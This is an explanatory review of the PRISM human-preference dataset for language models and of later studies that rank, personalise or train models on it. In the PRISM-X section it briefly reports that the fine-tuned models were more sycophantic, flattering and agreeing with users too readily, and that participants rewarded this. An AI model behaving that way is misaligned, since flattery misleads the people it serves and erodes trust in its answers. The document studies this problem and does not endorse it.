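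Critics could also object to the length of the responses. The researchers told every model to keep to about 50 words, so that participants would have less to read and would not favour a response just because it was long. Fifty words is very little space for a question such as whether abortion is wrong. The instruction also did not work well, because responses averaged 89 words and their length still varied from model to model. Some broke off mid-sentence at a hard limit.

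What people prefer may not be good for them. A participant may give a high score to a false answer because it is well laid out, or choose an offensive model because it is more fun to talk to. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge both risks and warn against treating the ratings as objective truth. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good because they wanted to record disagreement. PRISM is therefore suited to studying what different people like, but a developer who trained a model on the scores alone would need another way to check for accuracy and harm. Participants could also choose only among models that companies had already tuned, so they may never have seen the behaviour they would have liked best.

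The last objection concerns what participants get in return. Kirk and colleagues call PRISM "participation as work", meaning that it offers people fair pay and credit for their contributions. Many participants said they enjoyed the task or learned from it. But the researchers admit that participants have no guaranteed share in the profits from better models and no power to change how deployed models behave. That power lies largely with the companies that develop the models. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave PRISM credits or research access.

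## What PRISM found and how later work has used it

### What participants want from an AI

PRISM participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter in a language model, but they disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values. Kirk and colleagues report standard deviations of only 14 to 16 points for the first three qualities and 26 for reflecting values. The answers about values averaged 54 and formed something close to a bell curve, so people were spread around the middle rather than split into two camps.

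Participants agreed less about factuality than the scores suggest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified the short instructions that all 1,500 participants had written for an AI. They found a request for truthfulness in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But some participants took truthfulness to mean claims with sources, some took it to mean expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about how human an AI should seem and how strict its guardrails should be. The percentages are approximate, since two people who classified the same sample agreed only moderately, and participants who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it.

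### Do different people start different conversations?

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues examined participants' opening messages. They used software to group messages with similar meanings into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the messages. For each topic, they ran a regression to estimate how much a trait such as age changes the chance of raising that topic when the other traits and the type of conversation stay the same.

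About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 99% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance if participants' traits made no difference. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did. The type of conversation participants were instructed to have was linked to every topic except climate change.

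People also gave different scores when the conversation was the same. In 40 cases, two or more participants sent identical messages and rated identical responses. Their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average, compared with 5.8 points when one person rated identical responses. Three participants asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17.

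These cases are weak evidence about people's values, because many of them were greetings. One reply to "Hello" received scores of 1, 24 and 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people have no preference about a routine greeting, so their ratings of it carry no information about their values. Some of the 35-point gap may also come from some participants scoring more harshly than others. The 5.8-point figure comes from identical responses to a single message, which the participant saw together, so it does not show whether the same person would give the same score a week later.

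### Do different people prefer different models?

For the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others in the opening round of a conversation. They used about 6,700 conversations by 1,246 participants, chosen so that each person contributed equal numbers of the three conversation types. A model won a comparison if it scored more than five points higher, and smaller gaps counted as ties. Ranking the models this way avoids assuming that a score of 70 means the same thing to everyone.

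PRISM turns the wins into a ranking with a random walk between models. The walk can start at any model, and at each step it picks a challenger at random. It moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of comparisons the challenger wins against the current model, and otherwise stays where it is. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends at that model in the long run.

Suppose there are three models. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 80%, and B beats C in 70%. From A, the walker picks B as challenger half the time and then moves with probability 0.4, so the chance of going from A to B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The other chances follow in the same way:

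| Current model | Next step at A | Next step at B | Next step at C | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 52% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 34% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 14% |

At these shares the walker arrives at each model as often as it leaves. A win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, because the walker spends more time at strong models and so has more chances to leave them for a model that beats them.

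The ranking changed with the topic and the participants. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings are now out of date.

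PRISM's rankings also differed from those on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. On the 14 models that both datasets covered, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM and some open models did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be because Arena users ask more about coding and other tasks, or because the participants and their incentives differ, but the comparison cannot separate these causes.

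#### Could the regional shifts be noise?

Kirk and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 participants and found that the scores were spread fairly evenly across the top ten models. With 100 people, each pair of models is compared only about 14 times, versus 168 times in the full dataset. A win rate based on 14 comparisons has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so chance alone can easily reorder models of similar quality.

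The regional groups were probably not much larger than this. PRISM had about 770 participants outside the UK and US samples, so Africa and Asia each likely contributed much closer to 100 people than to 1,246. The researchers report the regional changes as single ranks, without margins of error, and highlight each model's largest rise and fall. With so many models and groups to pick from, some of these changes would be large even if every region had the same preferences.

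The shifts of seven places are therefore weak evidence of regional taste. PaLM 2's fall in the US is smaller but is based on more people. A better test would draw random groups of participants, each the same size as a region's sample, and count how often a model moved as far. Even a shift that passed this test could reflect what people in a region ask about, because the researchers balanced the types of conversation but not the topics. Larger samples would also help. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a study of 28 newer models with 23,404 participants, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics to fill set groups, though only in the UK and the US.

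#### How much does style matter?

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether style explained the scores of about 30,000 opening responses. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 2.7 points higher, a list with one 7.2 points higher, and a refusal with one 9 points lower. Together, the seven features they tested explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. They also note that when at least one model refused, participants chose a non-refusal 73% of the time. Picking at random would give 75% if one model in four refused, so this figure is little evidence that participants avoided refusals.

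Style can still matter despite the 6% figure, because much of the variation in scores comes from differences between people and between prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, removed those differences by comparing only responses within the same conversation. The model's identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the remaining variation, and adding 12 features of the text raised this to 25.6%. Of the 12, length had the strongest association, although the survey did not ask about it and PRISM's designers had tried to hold it constant.

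### Who chooses the model for everyone else?

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens when one group's feedback decides which model everybody gets. They drew a panel from their US sample, found the model the panel rated highest on average, and treated that model as if it had been imposed on a wider population. They measured the population's welfare by its average rating of the model, or by how often its members chose the model when it was one of the opening responses. They repeated this for random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and for panels of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

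Small panels more often picked a model that the population liked less. Panels of men also tended to choose worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. The result for white panels was less expected. They appeared to choose slightly better than mixed panels for the whole sample, but worse for its non-white members. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Model | Average rating, white people (75% of population) | Average rating, non-white people (25%) | Average rating, everyone |
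|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 50 | 65.0 |
| Y | 66 | 60 | 64.5 |

A white panel picks X, which raises the overall average rating by half a point but gives non-white people a model they rate ten points lower. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the panel had chosen well for everyone.

The results were similar in the UK sample and when the researchers estimated missing ratings. They warn that the groups were small and that they cannot tell whether people wanted different responses or just asked about different things. The panels also came from the same samples that supplied the welfare ratings. Unlike an all-male panel, a mixed panel includes some of the women whose welfare the study measures, so chance quirks in those women's ratings favour the mixed panel.

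When the best model for the US sample appeared among up to four opening responses, participants chose it 45% of the time. Random choice among four would give 25%, so the model was clearly popular. But participants who saw it beside three others still preferred one of those more than half the time. Adding the other 17 models to the choice could only lower its share, so no model was the usual first choice of a majority.

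This supports the claim that no single model suits everyone only if suiting someone means being their favourite. Many people who chose another response may have liked the leading model's response nearly as much. The 45% is also an average over conversations, and one person may prefer different models for a recipe and for a question about religion. Even people with identical tastes would sometimes pick different models, because the quality of each model's responses varies.

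### Training models on PRISM

Since the PRISM paper won its award in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, other researchers have run experiments that it left for later. In the welfare study, Kirk and colleagues let each group choose only among existing models, but they wrote that an ideal version would train a model on each group's feedback. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did something close to this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using versions of Llama, Meta's open model.

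They used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to pick 145 PRISM participants who matched US adults on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained one model on this panel's comparisons and another on those of all 1,394 participants with usable data. To test the models, they used 75 rules for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions on each rule and ranked the models' answers. The panel's model beat the full-sample model in 61.8% of comparisons, although it had a tenth of the data, and beat a model trained on PRISM's own US sample in 57.6%.

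Another result weakens this apparent support for choosing raters carefully. Sana and her co-authors also trained a model on everyone's data, weighting each person by their chance of selection for the panel. On average, this gives the same training objective as using a panel, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52% of comparisons. If demographic balance were the main cause of the panel's advantage, weighting should have helped about as much. The particular 145 people drawn, or repeated training on a smaller dataset, may explain much of the difference. The ranking did hold in a check with shorter training. Only 56 of the 145 came from PRISM's US participants, and no human judged the answers.

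Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to the participants themselves. About two years after the original study, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. All four used Llama, mostly the version with 8 billion weights:

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating after the conversation, compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on PRISM, with adjustments learned for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
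| Fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Llama with a description of the person in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on the pooled ratings. Tailoring the model to the individual added only 1.5 points to the rating, and the difference in first choices was borderline statistically significant. Describing the person in the prompt made the results worse, partly because it led to shorter responses. The researchers caution that larger models would probably handle such prompts better.

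The pooled model's success does not prove that the diversity of PRISM's participants helped, since the experiment had no model trained on ratings from a narrow group. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer responses, and controlling for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. These models were also more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily, and they behaved more like a friend than a tool. Participants rewarded both traits, which supports the original warning that what people prefer may not be good for them.

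The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on that person's PRISM profile. It reproduced the broad ranking of the four models almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting individual preferences. Even with the participant's real conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. This is an empirical reason, besides the moral one, not to replace human raters with simulated ones.

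### Predicting what one person will prefer

If a person's profile revealed much about their preferences, it should help predict which of two responses they would score higher. Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations that they had held back from training. A simple model that ignored who the participant was got 65.8% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. They then tried to improve on it:

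| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated preferences, linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Add the person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Demographic profiles made the predictions worse, and the best personal information helped far less than a better general model did. The baseline figure is consistent with *PEBS* (2026), in which a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model ordered 64% of pairs correctly for PRISM participants not seen in training.

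Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in participants' preferences, especially in how much they favored longer responses. But the typical participant held only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's preferences separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. A profile of a person's preferences might become useful with many more conversations.

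Their analysis also helps explain why stated preferences matched later ratings so poorly. Participants who said that a quality mattered to them did not, on average, favour responses that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of it, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. They did favour models that other participants had rated highly on that quality, so the mismatch comes partly from how researchers measure qualities such as safety. More specific requests better predicted preferences about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

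### Larger datasets and the problem of similar responses

A larger sample does not help much if all the responses people can choose from express the same outlook. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, the range of their answers covered only 41% of the human preferences.

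Zhang and colleagues then tested whether PRISM's responses were varied enough to teach a model a particular set of values. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and responses but had an AI judge relabel them according to which response was, for example, more traditional. Models trained on these labels barely changed, winning close to half of comparisons with the original model. The researchers then had a single model write four responses representing diverse values for each prompt. Fine-tuning on these raised the win rate to around 70–90%. Because the judge's labels had replaced the human ratings, the weak result with PRISM's data was due to its responses rather than its participants.

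They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset that improves on PRISM in several ways but covers far fewer countries:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | 5 |
| Rounds of comparison | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts rated by at least ten people | None by design | 2,582 |

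More conversations per person should make individual tastes easier to estimate. Having many people rate the same responses also lets researchers measure disagreement directly, which they could do with PRISM only in the 40 cases that arose by accident.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that both datasets cover too few places, and they criticise PRISM because its participants are mostly white and highly educated. They started from a values survey with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They used language models to turn the survey answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into invented questions, each with a response the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on the data reflected their country's values better than the comparison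 models did.

The method can be used in countries where recruiting raters online is hard. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on Prolific, which also limited PRISM's reach. But the survey respondents never saw the responses that the dataset lists as their preferences. GPT-4o was poor at predicting individual PRISM participants, which is a reason to trust such data more for a country's broad values than for any one person's wishes.
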